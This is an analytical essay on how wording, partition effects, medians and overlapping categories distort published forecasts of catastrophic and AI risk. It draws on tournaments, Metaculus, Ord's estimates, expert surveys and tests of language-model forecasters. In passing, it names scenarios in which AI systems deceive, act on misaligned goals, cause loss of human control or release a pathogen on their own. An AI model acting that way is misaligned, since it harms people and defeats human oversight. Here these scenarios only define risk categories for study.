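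The job question shows that the effect also occurs when people have some relevant information. Participants knew that one applicant in ten would get an offer, and they had read part of a recommendation letter that called this applicant cheerful, bright and hardworking. The wording still moved the average answer by 12 points.

The IBM question is the closest of the five to a catastrophe forecast, because its equal share is only 1 in 30. Both groups' averages were about six times that, so the wording accounted for little of the error. Among participants who answered this question first, the averages were further apart (21.9% and 13.9%), but only one of two tests met the stricter standard that Ding and Feldman had set for such follow-up analyses. Ding and Feldman also asked participants to choose between $10 for certain and $50 if IBM's shares rose the most. In 2003, 23% of participants had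 taken a similar gamble with the yes-or-no wording, against 11% with the list wording. In the repeat, the figures were 21% and 24%, so the effect did not reappear. The original participants had a chance of winning real money, while the new ones only imagined it, which may or may not explain the difference.

The pull can also affect how people divide money. In *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, members of an American college community divided student aid among income brackets. They gave more to poorer families, but the amount they gave to households with incomes of $75,000 or less depended heavily on how the experimenters had arbitrarily drawn the brackets. The choice of categories could easily have the same effect on a ministry dividing a safety budget among AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

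### A small pull on a small probability

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* proposes a simple model in which a judged probability is a mixture of two things: the support for the event and an equal share for every possibility on offer. In simplified form,

*judged probability = (1 − λ) × belief + λ × 1/K*

Here K is the number of possibilities, and λ measures how strongly the answer is biased toward equal shares. At λ = 0, the list has no effect.

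Suppose the panel from the earlier example believes what it did in its first year, with 3% for AI alone and 9% for all five kinds of catastrophe together. Let λ be 5%, an invented value. If the panel answers a yes-or-no question about AI alone, K is 2 and the answer is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 5.4%. If it fills in a list of the five kinds plus "no catastrophe", K is 6 and the figure for AI alone is about 3.7%. A publisher who switched from the first format to the second would report a fall of nearly a third, even though nobody had moved an overlap case or changed their mind about AI.

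The total changes as well:

| How the panel answers | Total for all catastrophes |
|---|---|
| One yes-or-no question about any catastrophe | 11.1% |
| One list with five kinds and "no catastrophe" | 12.7% |
| Five yes-or-no questions, added up | 21.1% |

The separate questions give the highest total because the pull towards one half inflates each of the five answers. A professional forecaster would presumably resist equal shares more strongly when the event is so unlikely. But even if λ is only 1%, the single question gives 9.4% and the five separate ones add up to 11.4%. The pull distorts small probabilities more because it is large compared with the belief. An extra half a percentage point barely changes an election forecast of 40%, but it would increase a forecast of 1% by half.

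*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found partition dependence even when people gave a range, in both the lower and upper limits, although people who know little could simply have given a wide range. Subtracting answers works better, at least in theory. Suppose someone judges the chance that a disaster kills at most a million people, and then the chance that it kills at most a billion. Both are yes-or-no questions, so the pull adds the same amount, λ/2, to each answer, and subtracting the first from the second cancels it. The difference is still too small by a factor of 1 − λ, which an analyst can correct by rescaling.

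Many expert surveys now use online forms or workbooks, with no interviewer to ask what an answer means. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) models these answers as a mixture of the expert's real belief, partition dependence and anchoring on the answers to earlier questions. If the model is right, a figure for AI risk could depend partly on which question came just before it.

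### Language models as forecasters

A language model can answer each forecasting question in a separate session, with no memory of its other answers, so nothing forces the answers to add up. Researchers can also ask it far more questions than a person would be willing to answer.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with access to news searches. They took 1,587 questions about real events from ForecastBench, which collects them from prediction markets and public datasets. For each question, a second language model wrote related ones, including the opposite of the original and a set of alternatives, exactly one of which had to come true. The probabilities for these alternatives should add up to 100%.

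The forecaster's probabilities often didn't add up to 1. The squared error was 0.224 for the sets of alternatives and 0.047 for pairs of opposites. If these figures are the average squared gap between the sum and 1, as their names suggest, the typical gaps were about 47 and 22 percentage points. People's probabilities also come closer to adding up for opposites than for longer lists, but part of the difference here may simply come from adding up more answers. Averaging ten runs of the forecaster reduced the combined error by only 42%. Purely random errors should have shrunk much more, so most of the inconsistency was probably systematic.

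Models can err in opposite directions. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested two systems on classification, asking separately whether each of three exclusive labels applied to an item. For a system called Jev, the three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and their sum exceeded 1 for 159 of 160 items, which resembles human judgements. For Qwen3.8-27B, they added up to 0.71. Jev gave too high a probability to any statement about a single label, and this excess is added once for a pair of opposites but three times for a set of three labels. The answers to the panel's five yes-or-no questions add up to too much for the same reason.

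Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the inconsistency of models' probabilities by how much money a bettor could make from it. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, and it exists only if the probabilities contradict each other. They asked 15 models about future share returns and collected 365,100 answers. In one case, a model gave 40% to a moderate fall, 38.33% to a moderate rise and 81.67% to either of the two. The parts add up to only 78.33%, so betting on both parts and against the whole would make a sure profit of about 1.1% of the money staked. The average sure profit ranged from about 0.2% for the most consistent model to about 20% for the least consistent. Inconsistency was worse when questions linked two companies or several days, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

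A forecaster estimating the risks from AI, pathogens and the overlap between them has to answer linked questions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had already tested older models on the inclusion–exclusion rule. They asked for the probability of each of two events, of at least one happening and of both happening. OpenAI's o1-mini failed this check on 65% of the question sets that came from prediction markets. It failed a set if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

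More consistent models also tend to be more accurate. Across the 15 models in Andrews and Sarkar's study, the rankings by consistency and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. But in Paleka and colleagues' tests, accuracy was closely related to performance on conditional probabilities and had almost no relation to performance on the inclusion–exclusion check.

It is easy to make forecasts add up, but this may not make them more accurate. Yuan and colleagues found that adjusting GPT-5.1's forecasts mathematically to make them consistent reduced their error by 2.8%. Having another language model reconcile them also made them consistent, but increased the error by 4%. The best method, training a model to read the reasoning behind each forecast before adjusting it, reduced the error by 9.3% but left some inconsistency. In an extreme example from Andrews and Sarkar, a forecaster is consistent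 but inaccurate because he is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%. Estimates of catastrophic risk can also be badly wrong even when they add up.

### Experts and events without precedent

Most of the experiments on people used students or online volunteers, who judged fairly ordinary events. In one of the few exceptions, 32 men with experience of planning searches for missing people gave probabilities for an invented case. Those who first considered five ways the missing person might have left the search area gave a higher probability that he had left it than those who first considered scenarios inside the area. Most of the men also gave individual scenarios probabilities that added up to too much. Their experience evidently didn't prevent these effects, even on a question close to their own work.

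Professional forecasters have made similar mistakes about international crises. Yudkowsky describes a study by Tversky and Kahneman at a forecasting congress. One group of analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the same suspension would follow, and gave significantly higher answers. Every case that fits the second description also fits the first, so the second can't be more likely. But the invasion gave the second group a story about how relations might break down. For the same reason, people asked about "nuclear war caused by an AI error" could give a higher probability than other people asked about "nuclear war".

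People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening is 52%, and most people guess lower. Yudkowsky points out that human extinction is this kind of event because it could have many different causes. A forecaster who estimates the chance of "extinction from any cause" as a single question may therefore go too low, though adding up separate estimates for each cause may give too high a figure.

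The experiments on description can't show whether the sum of the parts or the estimate for the whole is nearer the truth. If the parts add up to 21% and the whole is 11%, at least one answer is wrong, and both may be. With causes of death, researchers can compare the answers with records. Lichtenstein and colleagues did so in 1978 and found that people greatly overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. A tendency to move estimates towards equal shares would produce that pattern, but newspaper coverage could too, since a later study found that the errors closely followed how often each cause appeared in the press.

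If catastrophes are like rare causes of death, forecasters probably overestimate each named risk. Yudkowsky suspects that they underestimate the risk of human extinction, because people tend to treat the worst disaster they have experienced as the worst that can happen. People on flood plains, for example, prepare for floods like the last one. Both arguments extend findings about familiar dangers to an unfamiliar one, and there is no record of human extinctions to check them against.

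The evidence is stronger on comparisons between published figures. If one survey asks about AI in a separate question and another includes it in a list of risks, the answers could differ even if the respondents believe the same things. Measuring this effect among people who study catastrophes requires the same specialists to forecast both the named risks and the total. A forecasting tournament collected such forecasts in 2022.

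## Do forecasts for named risks add up to the forecast for the total?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran that contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, reports 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-run questions, and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or catastrophic risk in general. They first forecast alone, then argued in teams and revised their figures. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so for distant dates the institute rewarded people who correctly predicted the other participants' answers.

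The tournament used two severity thresholds. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Participants gave a figure for the total risk as a separate question, so nobody calculated it from the parts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these median forecasts by superforecasters for the period to 2100 (the sums are added here):

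| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Pathogens, natural and engineered | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the four | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total, as a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |

The named causes fall about 1 point short of the total for catastrophe. For extinction they make up less than half of it.

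A shortfall is odd, because the two distortions most likely to affect such a list, the unpacking effect and overlap cases, both tend to make separately judged parts add up to too much. This list had overlap cases, such as a nuclear war started by an AI system. Teams arguing about AI listed bioweapons and nuclear weapons among the ways it might kill people, and the nuclear question covered any deaths that would not have happened without nuclear weapons.

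The experts' extinction forecasts for named risks also add up to less than their forecast for the total. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median domain expert's total as 6%. The AI experts gave 3% for AI, the biological experts gave 1.01% for pathogens, and a reader of the announcement quotes 0.55% from the experts on nuclear war. These add up to about 4.6%, or three quarters of the total. This comparison is rougher because each figure comes from a different group of people and only seven biological experts answered.

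### Causes missing from the list

The simplest explanation is that some catastrophes have causes outside the four categories. The list omits conventional war, human-made climate change, and dangers nobody has thought of yet.

Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, gave probabilities for many possible precursors of an existential catastrophe and then for anything they had left out. They gave this leftover category one of the highest probabilities, although they had tried hard to list everything. One member found this worrying because ordinary methods of updating a probability fail when the right possibility isn't among those under consideration. Another suggested counting how many past catastrophes would have come as a surprise.

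Causes outside the four categories could easily explain why the forecasts for named risks add up to less than the forecast for catastrophe overall. These other causes would have to account for about 12% of the total if the four categories didn't overlap, and somewhat more if they did.

For extinction the explanation is much harder to believe. Unnamed causes would need a probability of 0.53% by 2100, more than the superforecasters gave AI. The forecasts for 2050 are even harder to explain this way. Superforecasters put extinction by then at 0.03% from AI, 0.01% from nuclear weapons and 0.0014% from other natural causes, against a total of 0.3%. There is no pathogen figure for 2050, but it shouldn't exceed the 0.012% given for 2100. The named causes therefore add up to at most 0.053%, which leaves about 0.25% for everything else, or eight times the figure for AI. It seems unlikely that people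 who had spent months discussing extinction thought unlisted dangers were so much more likely to cause it than the listed ones.

### A separate survey with fewer people

Participants answered the pathogen questions privately, without written arguments, in separate surveys before and after the tournament, because its funders worried that an open discussion of deadly pathogens might give someone dangerous ideas. The pathogen figures in the table come from the later survey, which 73 of the 89 superforecasters completed, according to Williams.

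Losing a few respondents can change a median substantially. Among all 88 superforecasters who answered the question, the median forecast for extinction from AI was 0.38%. Among the 78 who also took part in the survey afterwards, the median of the same forecasts was 0.225%, about two fifths lower.

The pathogen figure for catastrophe would have to be about 2.9% instead of 1.8% to close the gap, which a different set of respondents might conceivably produce. No plausible change in respondents would close the gap for extinction, because the pathogen figure would have to be about 45 times higher.

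Williams describes another mismatch, in which experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to pathogens causing mass death, but the two groups largely agreed about specific routes, such as laboratory leaks and bioweapons. Perhaps one or both groups didn't connect the overall danger with the routes to it. Or the experts may have had in mind a route that the questions missed, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on purpose. The tournament asked about attacks by states and by "non-state actors", defined as individuals, groups or organisations without official ties to a government. An AI system acting on its own is arguably neither. If so, the questions about routes left out a case where AI and biological risks overlap, even though it counted towards the total risk from pathogens.

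### Why medians don't add up

All these figures are medians, and medians need not add up even when every forecaster is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people forecast two mutually exclusive dangers, A and B, which are the only ones:

| | Danger A | Danger B | Own total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Second forecaster | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Third forecaster | 1% | 1% | 2% |
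| Median | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Mean | 1.33% | 1.33% | 2.67% |

Each forecaster's total is the sum of their two figures, but the medians for A and B add up to 2% while the median total is 3%. The first two forecasters agree that the overall danger is 3% but disagree about its source, so the high figure for each danger doesn't raise its median. The means add up exactly, as they always do when the same people answer every question consistently.

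The sum of the medians can also be higher than the median total. If the three forecasters had given (2, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 2), the medians would add up to 4% and the median total would be 2%. The difference depends on how the forecasts vary between people. If the forecasters fall in the same order, from least to most worried, for AI and for every other risk, the medians add up to exactly the median total. The institute found a strong correlation between worry about AI and worry about other risks in the tournament, but a strong correlation doesn't mean the order is identical. When a few people give very high figures and the order differs between risks, the median total tends to be higher than the sum of the medians.

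The tournament's extinction forecasts varied widely. One analyst converted each participant's forecast into an annual risk, leaving out those who had answered exactly zero. For AI, the 95th-percentile forecast was about 490,000 times the 5th-percentile one. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of argument didn't materially move either the specialists or the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute took up this disagreement again in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

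The same analyst's figures allow a comparison of medians with means. They cover superforecasters and experts together and leave out pathogens:

| Annual extinction risk | AI | Nuclear | Other natural | Sum | Total, asked separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0129% | 0.0013% | 0.0001% | 0.014% | 0.029% |
| Mean | 0.120% | 0.021% | 0.008% | 0.149% | 0.165% |

The medians add up to half the median total, much as they did for superforecasters alone. The means add up to 90% of the mean total, leaving 10% for pathogens and all unnamed causes. So most of the apparent gap in extinction risk probably comes from using medians.

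This evidence supports only a "probably", because the means depend heavily on a few very worried people, whose highest forecast for extinction from AI is 3.19% a year. If AI makes up nearly all of those people's totals, the means could almost add up even if everyone else's forecasts left a wide gap between the sum of the named risks and the total. A better test would be to subtract the sum of each forecaster's named risks from that person's own total and look at the typical remainder.

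Some of the gap might also come from how people express very small probabilities. Readers of the announcement noticed that, in the institute's survey of the public, estimates of extinction were about six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds ("1 in ...") than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect. Still, the superforecasters' median total is exactly 1%, which looks like a round figure people use to mean "very unlikely". If so, the total is too high, and the forecasts for the named causes may be about right.

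The median is still a reasonable choice for a single question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that taking the median improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasts. But short-run accuracy doesn't show which total to believe. The same paper found no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

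### Shares that exceed 100%

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can register and make forecasts, the forecasts for named risks add up to more than the forecast for the total. In 2018 a user called Tamay started a series of questions named after Ragnarök. Most ask whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to a particular cause, such as AI or nuclear war. The forecast for the total comes from *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), which counts a fall of that size within any period of five years. Multiplying the total by a cause's share gives the chance of a catastrophe from that cause. For example, if the total is 35% and AI's share is 25%, the chance of a catastrophe due to AI is about 9%.

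If every catastrophe had one cause, and only one catastrophe counted, the shares assigned to each cause would add up to 100%. Two readers on the Effective Altruism Forum added them up and got 132% and 150%. Neither total has a clear date, but the first must be later than 29 December 2021, because it includes a catch-all question that Tamay (2021) opened that day in *Ragnarök Question Series*. The shares were lower at other times. The table compares the 132% total with one assembled from several dates. The assembled total uses Metaculus' shares of 25% for AI (from *Ragnarök Question Series*), 26% for nuclear war, 23% for engineered organisms and 2.5% for nanotechnology, and takes the rest from the page for Tamay's catch-all question.

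| Cause | 132% reading | Mixed dates | Forecasters (mixed dates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 34% | 25% | 468 |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 26% | 244 |
| Engineered organisms | 27% | 23% | 222 |
| Other risks | 21% | 20.6% | 33 |
| Natural pandemics | 11% | 9% | 77 |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 6% | 10% | 283 |
| Nanotechnology | 3% | 2.5% | – |
| Sum | 132% | 116% | |

The reader who found a total of 132% wondered whether the extra 32 points measured the overlap between categories, especially between AI and engineered pathogens. But if all 32 points were overlap cases involving AI, only 2 of AI's 34 points would be left for AI alone, which the reader rightly found suspicious.

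The wording of the questions should also limit the overlap. A companion question in the series counts a catastrophe under AI if it is "principally due" to the deployment of AI systems, and few catastrophes have two principal causes. Forecasters could still disagree, however, about whether an AI-designed plague belongs under AI or biotechnology.

The shares in the mixed-date column add up to 116%, and separate catastrophes could explain more of the excess over 100% than overlap does, perhaps all of it. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, Tamay's own summary of the series, read the questions as covering every catastrophe up to 2100, not just the first, so a century with two catastrophes could count towards two shares. Multiplying these shares by the forecast total of 35% gives seven probabilities that add up to 40.6%. If the seven causes are independent, the chance of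 at least one catastrophe is 34.4%, almost the same as the forecast.

The higher sums do need something more. When the total risk is *p* and the causes are independent, the shares can add up to at most

*−ln(1 − p) / p*

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a total of 35%, the limit is 123%. At another time the total stood at 24%, which lowers the limit to 114%. To reach 132% without any overlap or dependence between causes, the total would have to be at least 44%, and to reach 150% it would have to be at least 58%.

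The most obvious remaining explanation is that different people answered each question. Only 33 forecasters answered the catch-all question, compared with 468 for the AI question. In the mixed-date column, the six named causes add up to 95.5%, which leaves 4.5% for anything else, but the 33 forecasters gave "other risks" 20.6%. A single group filling in one list would probably have noticed the conflict.

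Using medians doesn't seem to explain the excess. For nuclear war, the median share was 26% and the mean was 30.3%, so for that cause at least, using the mean would have made the sum larger.

Because the crowds differ, subtracting the named risks from the total is also an unreliable way to estimate the risk from unnamed causes. One reader of Tamay's summary noticed that the named risks and the total both seemed to be about 14%, and asked whether forecasters thought an unknown cause was unlikely. Other commenters cautioned against concluding this because different users had answered each question, and one explained that the corresponding total was somewhat higher.

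The method of combining forecasters' answers matters even more. Metaculus has published both a community forecast and one that gives more weight to forecasters with better track records. At one point, the series implied a 12.16% chance of losing more than 95% of humanity using the community forecasts and 3.66% using the weighted ones. A difference that large would make any overlap between the categories hard to detect.

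Between June 2022 and September 2023, the weighted forecast for an AI catastrophe doubled from 3.06% to 6.16%, while the one for biotechnology fell from 2.21% to 1.52%. The fall could mean that forecasters became less worried about engineered pathogens, or that they began to count some of them as AI catastrophes. The total in Tamay's summary is also out of date. The text still gives about a 1.9% chance of near extinction from all causes together, although the updated table puts AI alone at 3.39%.

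### One author's table

Toby Ord's table in *The Precipice* (2020) gives one person's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, so medians and differences between groups of forecasters don't complicate the comparison. Ord gives AI 1 in 10 and engineered pandemics 1 in 30. He gives nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage 1 in 1,000 each. Natural pandemics get 1 in 10,000, as do all other natural risks combined.

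Ord also has two catch-all entries for risks of human origin. "Other" risks, at 1 in 50, are those he discusses but doesn't list separately, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. "Unforeseen" risks, at 1 in 30, the same as his estimate for engineered pandemics, are those nobody has identified yet. Together the two entries contribute 5.3 percentage points.

The entries in Ord's table add up to 19.0%, or about 1 in 5. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 17.8%, which rounds to his total of 1 in 6 (16.7%). He warns beside the table that the numbers don't quite add up, partly because an exact match would suggest more precision than they have. The difference between 17.8% and 16.7% is too small to matter, given his threefold margin of error.

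Hadshar's comparison lists only Ord's figures for AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other natural risks, which add up to 13.4%. Someone who didn't know that Ord also included catch-all entries might conclude that he had made a mistake. Those entries account for 28% of the sum of all his figures. If the superforecasters had reserved the same proportion for causes outside their list, their sum for extinction would have risen from 0.47% to about 0.65%, still well short of 1%. Their sum for catastrophe would have risen to about 11%, more than their total.

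In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk published in 2024, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since his book and that the risk from nuclear war had risen. He had put each at 1 in 1,000, so even removing the climate risk and tripling the nuclear risk would raise his sum by only 0.1 percentage points.

An older list of risks had overlapping categories. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom informally surveyed people attending a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The median estimates of extinction by 2100 were 5% each for AI and for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 4% for all wars, 2% for an engineered pandemic, 1% for nuclear wars, and smaller figures for nanotechnology accidents, natural pandemics and nuclear terrorism. They add up to 17.6%, close to the median total of 19%. But "all wars" includes nuclear wars, so the sum counts that 1% twice.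 Counting it once gives 16.6%. The respondents had also chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, and Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to treat the results with caution.

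## How much does the estimate of AI risk depend on where its boundary lies?

Ord's figure for AI makes up more than half of the sum of the estimates in his table, so drawing the boundary of that category elsewhere would change the table considerably. Other researchers have drawn it in many different places.

### One bioweapon in two categories

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran the project as a Delphi study, in which the experts answered anonymously, saw each other's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought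 each level was over the next five years. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage of another kind. The full scale, which MIT FutureTech has put online, covers ten kinds of harm, including a global loss of privacy and the collapse of democracy worldwide. Experts had to rate harm by whichever kind reached the highest level. A cyberattack that costs more than $100 billion and kills nobody is therefore in the same class as human extinction.

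Without new measures, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. If governments and companies take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, both estimates fall to 12%.

These two categories overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the cause is misuse, accident or misalignment (an AI system pursuing unintended goals). Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. They took their 24 categories from a collection of 1,725 documented risks. Its compilers put each risk under the most relevant heading but did not treat the headings as mutually exclusive.

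The two figures alone leave a wide range for the combined risk:

| Relation between the two kinds of catastrophe | With new measures | Without |
|---|---|---|
| One category contains the other | 12% | 21.5% |
| The two happen independently | 22.6% | 38.0% |
| The two never both happen | 24% | 42.5% |

The definitions suggest an answer near the top row of the table. Most ways of using AI as a weapon involve one of the dangerous capabilities, so the weapons category should lie almost entirely inside the dangerous capabilities category. But experts gave both categories 12%, which would then leave no probability for catastrophes that dangerous capabilities cause through misalignment or accident. Experts gave misalignment, which the study also lists as a separate category, 9% even with new measures. Either the experts didn't read the categories that way, or the people who rated one category were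 more worried than those who rated the other.

Other categories on the list describe causes of these catastrophes. "Competitive dynamics", at 16.6% without new measures, is the danger that developers racing each other will release unsafe systems. If a company rushed out a model and terrorists used it to make a pathogen, the resulting pandemic would fit three of the five highest-rated categories.

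The range for all 24 risks together is too wide to be useful. Without new measures, 18 of them each have a chance above 10% and the other six each have a chance above 5%, so the figures add up to more than 210%. If the risks are treated as independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at least 89%, but Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of reading because they didn't ask for that chance and think the outcomes are probably correlated. The press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), also advises against combining the figures because the categories overlap.

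News reports made these estimates easy to misread. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, an article about the fear of an AI-made pathogen, gave a 12% chance for dangerous capabilities and "another 12%" for weapons, which could lead readers to add the two. It also placed help with biological weapons inside the top-ranked category. But neither 12% is an estimate for bioweapons alone, since both also cover other risks such as cyberattacks. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reported 21.5% and 21% from the same study. Someone who read the two articles a few months apart might conclude that experts had become much more worried, but the figures differed only because of the assumption about new measures.

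The severity threshold affects the estimate at least as much as the categories do. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% for roughly 800 million deaths, for 2030. All 24 risks in their own study have estimated probabilities above 5%. Part of this gap must come from the study's lower threshold, although the forecasters were also different people.

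In pilot tests, the threshold for a catastrophic loss was $10 billion. The researchers raised it to $100 billion because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. With the lower threshold, an expert could have given such a risk a probability of almost 100% without predicting anything new. The change left a gap between "severe" losses, which stop at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, so a loss of $50 billion does not fit any level.

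### A wider outcome and a longer period

Changing the outcome and the period can turn a huge disagreement into a small one. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists, and the 11 concerned participants were all specialists. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions that might settle the matter. These were their median forecasts at the end:

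| Event | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes severe harm within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

"Severe harm" includes extinction, a major fall in population, and very low self-reported well-being. The concerned group's figure is about 170 times the sceptics' in the first row but only a third higher in the second. A journalist could use this study to report either that experts disagree wildly about AI risk or that they broadly agree.

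The two rows differ in both the outcome and the period, so we can't tell from them which change closed the gap. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, the risk by 2100 would be roughly 2.7%. The longer period would then account for a factor of 11 (from 2.7% to 30%), and the wider outcome for a factor of 22 (from 0.12% to 2.7%).

The sceptics probably didn't spread their risk that evenly over time. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, against 2045 for the concerned group. If most of the danger they foresee comes after 2450, their risk before 2100 is below 2.7%, and the longer period explains more of the change. Forecasts of severe harm by 2100, or of existential catastrophe over a thousand years, would separate the effect of the longer period from the effect of the type of harm counted.

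A risk estimate that stops at 2100 doesn't show where the two groups agreed. They didn't differ much about the technology itself. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking. Many of the sceptics also considered their own forecasts of existential risk worryingly high.

### Loss of control and other routes

In 2023 a group of analysts built a model that sorts AI catastrophes by whether humans lose control of an AI system. They started with Metaculus forecasts of a 38% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 46% chance that such a catastrophe would be due to AI, and multiplied them to get about 17%. They divided this by 65%, their estimate of the chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) by 2070. This gave them about a 26%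 chance of an AI catastrophe if AGI arrives by then.

Next they drew a tree of 16 scenarios, which differ in how fiercely developers compete, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several dominate, and whether those systems are misaligned. For each scenario they judged how often a catastrophe would involve loss of control and how often humanity would recover. The estimated risk of a catastrophe with no recovery was 11.7%, made up of 5.7% from loss of control and 6.0% from all other routes, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that AI makes more likely while people are still in charge.

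Some cases fit both halves. A misaligned system might damage public debate so badly that a nuclear war follows. The analysts assigned all such mixtures to loss of control. Suppose that a third of the 5.7% consists of these mixtures, an invented share, and that another team files them under their other cause:

| | Loss of control | Other routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed cases under loss of control | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
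| Mixed cases under other routes | 3.8% | 7.9% | 11.7% |

Counting the mixed cases under the other routes makes those routes look twice as likely as loss of control. The analysts wanted to persuade a large funder to look beyond loss of control, but they assigned every doubtful case to loss of control, so any other attribution rule would have strengthened their argument.

The estimates also change if the model counts all global catastrophes, including those from which humanity recovers. Loss of control then gets 9.1% and the other routes get 16.9%.

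The total is a weaker point because it rests on the Metaculus question about catastrophes due to AI. Forecasters could reasonably count a nuclear war that AI merely made more likely under nuclear war rather than AI. The total that the model divides up may therefore leave out many of the cases it assigns to the other routes. If so, both the 6.0% and the 11.7% are too low. The calculation also assumes that no AI catastrophe happens by 2100 unless AGI arrives by 2070, and dropping that assumption would lower the 26%.

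### Three wordings of a survey question

The research project AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, as described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The survey used three wordings of a question about extinction, and each participant saw only one. The broadest asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A narrower one asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome. The third added a 100-year limit to the broad wording.

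The loss-of-control wording describes a special case of the broad one, yet its median was higher. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the broad wording. IFLScience, which mistakes the medians for means, also gives 5% for the 100-year wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives 5% for every median except one, which is 10%. The 10% must therefore be the median for the loss-of-control wording.

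Different people answered each wording, so no participant contradicted themselves. As with the forecasts about an invasion of Poland, people probably gave higher answers to the narrower wording because it supplied a story.

But the difference may be smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. Depending on the wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of participants gave a probability of at least 10%. (One sentence in the paper has "greater than 10%", which can't be right if no median is above 10%.) The wording with 51.4% has a median of 10% because just over half of the participants who answered it gave 10% or more. If about 2% of them had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median could have dropped to 5%.

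The same caution applies to changes over time. AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the median for the broad wording had risen from 5% to 10%. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. With all three wordings combined, 51% of participants gave at least 10%, so the combined median only just reached 10%.

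AI researchers seem to have become more worried, but saying that their estimate of extinction risk doubled would exaggerate the change. Comparing the 10% for loss of control from 2023 with the 10% for the broad wording from 2024 would show no change. The sample is also a weak guide to expert opinion in general. About a tenth of the people invited replied, and Portfolio notes that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts recruits.

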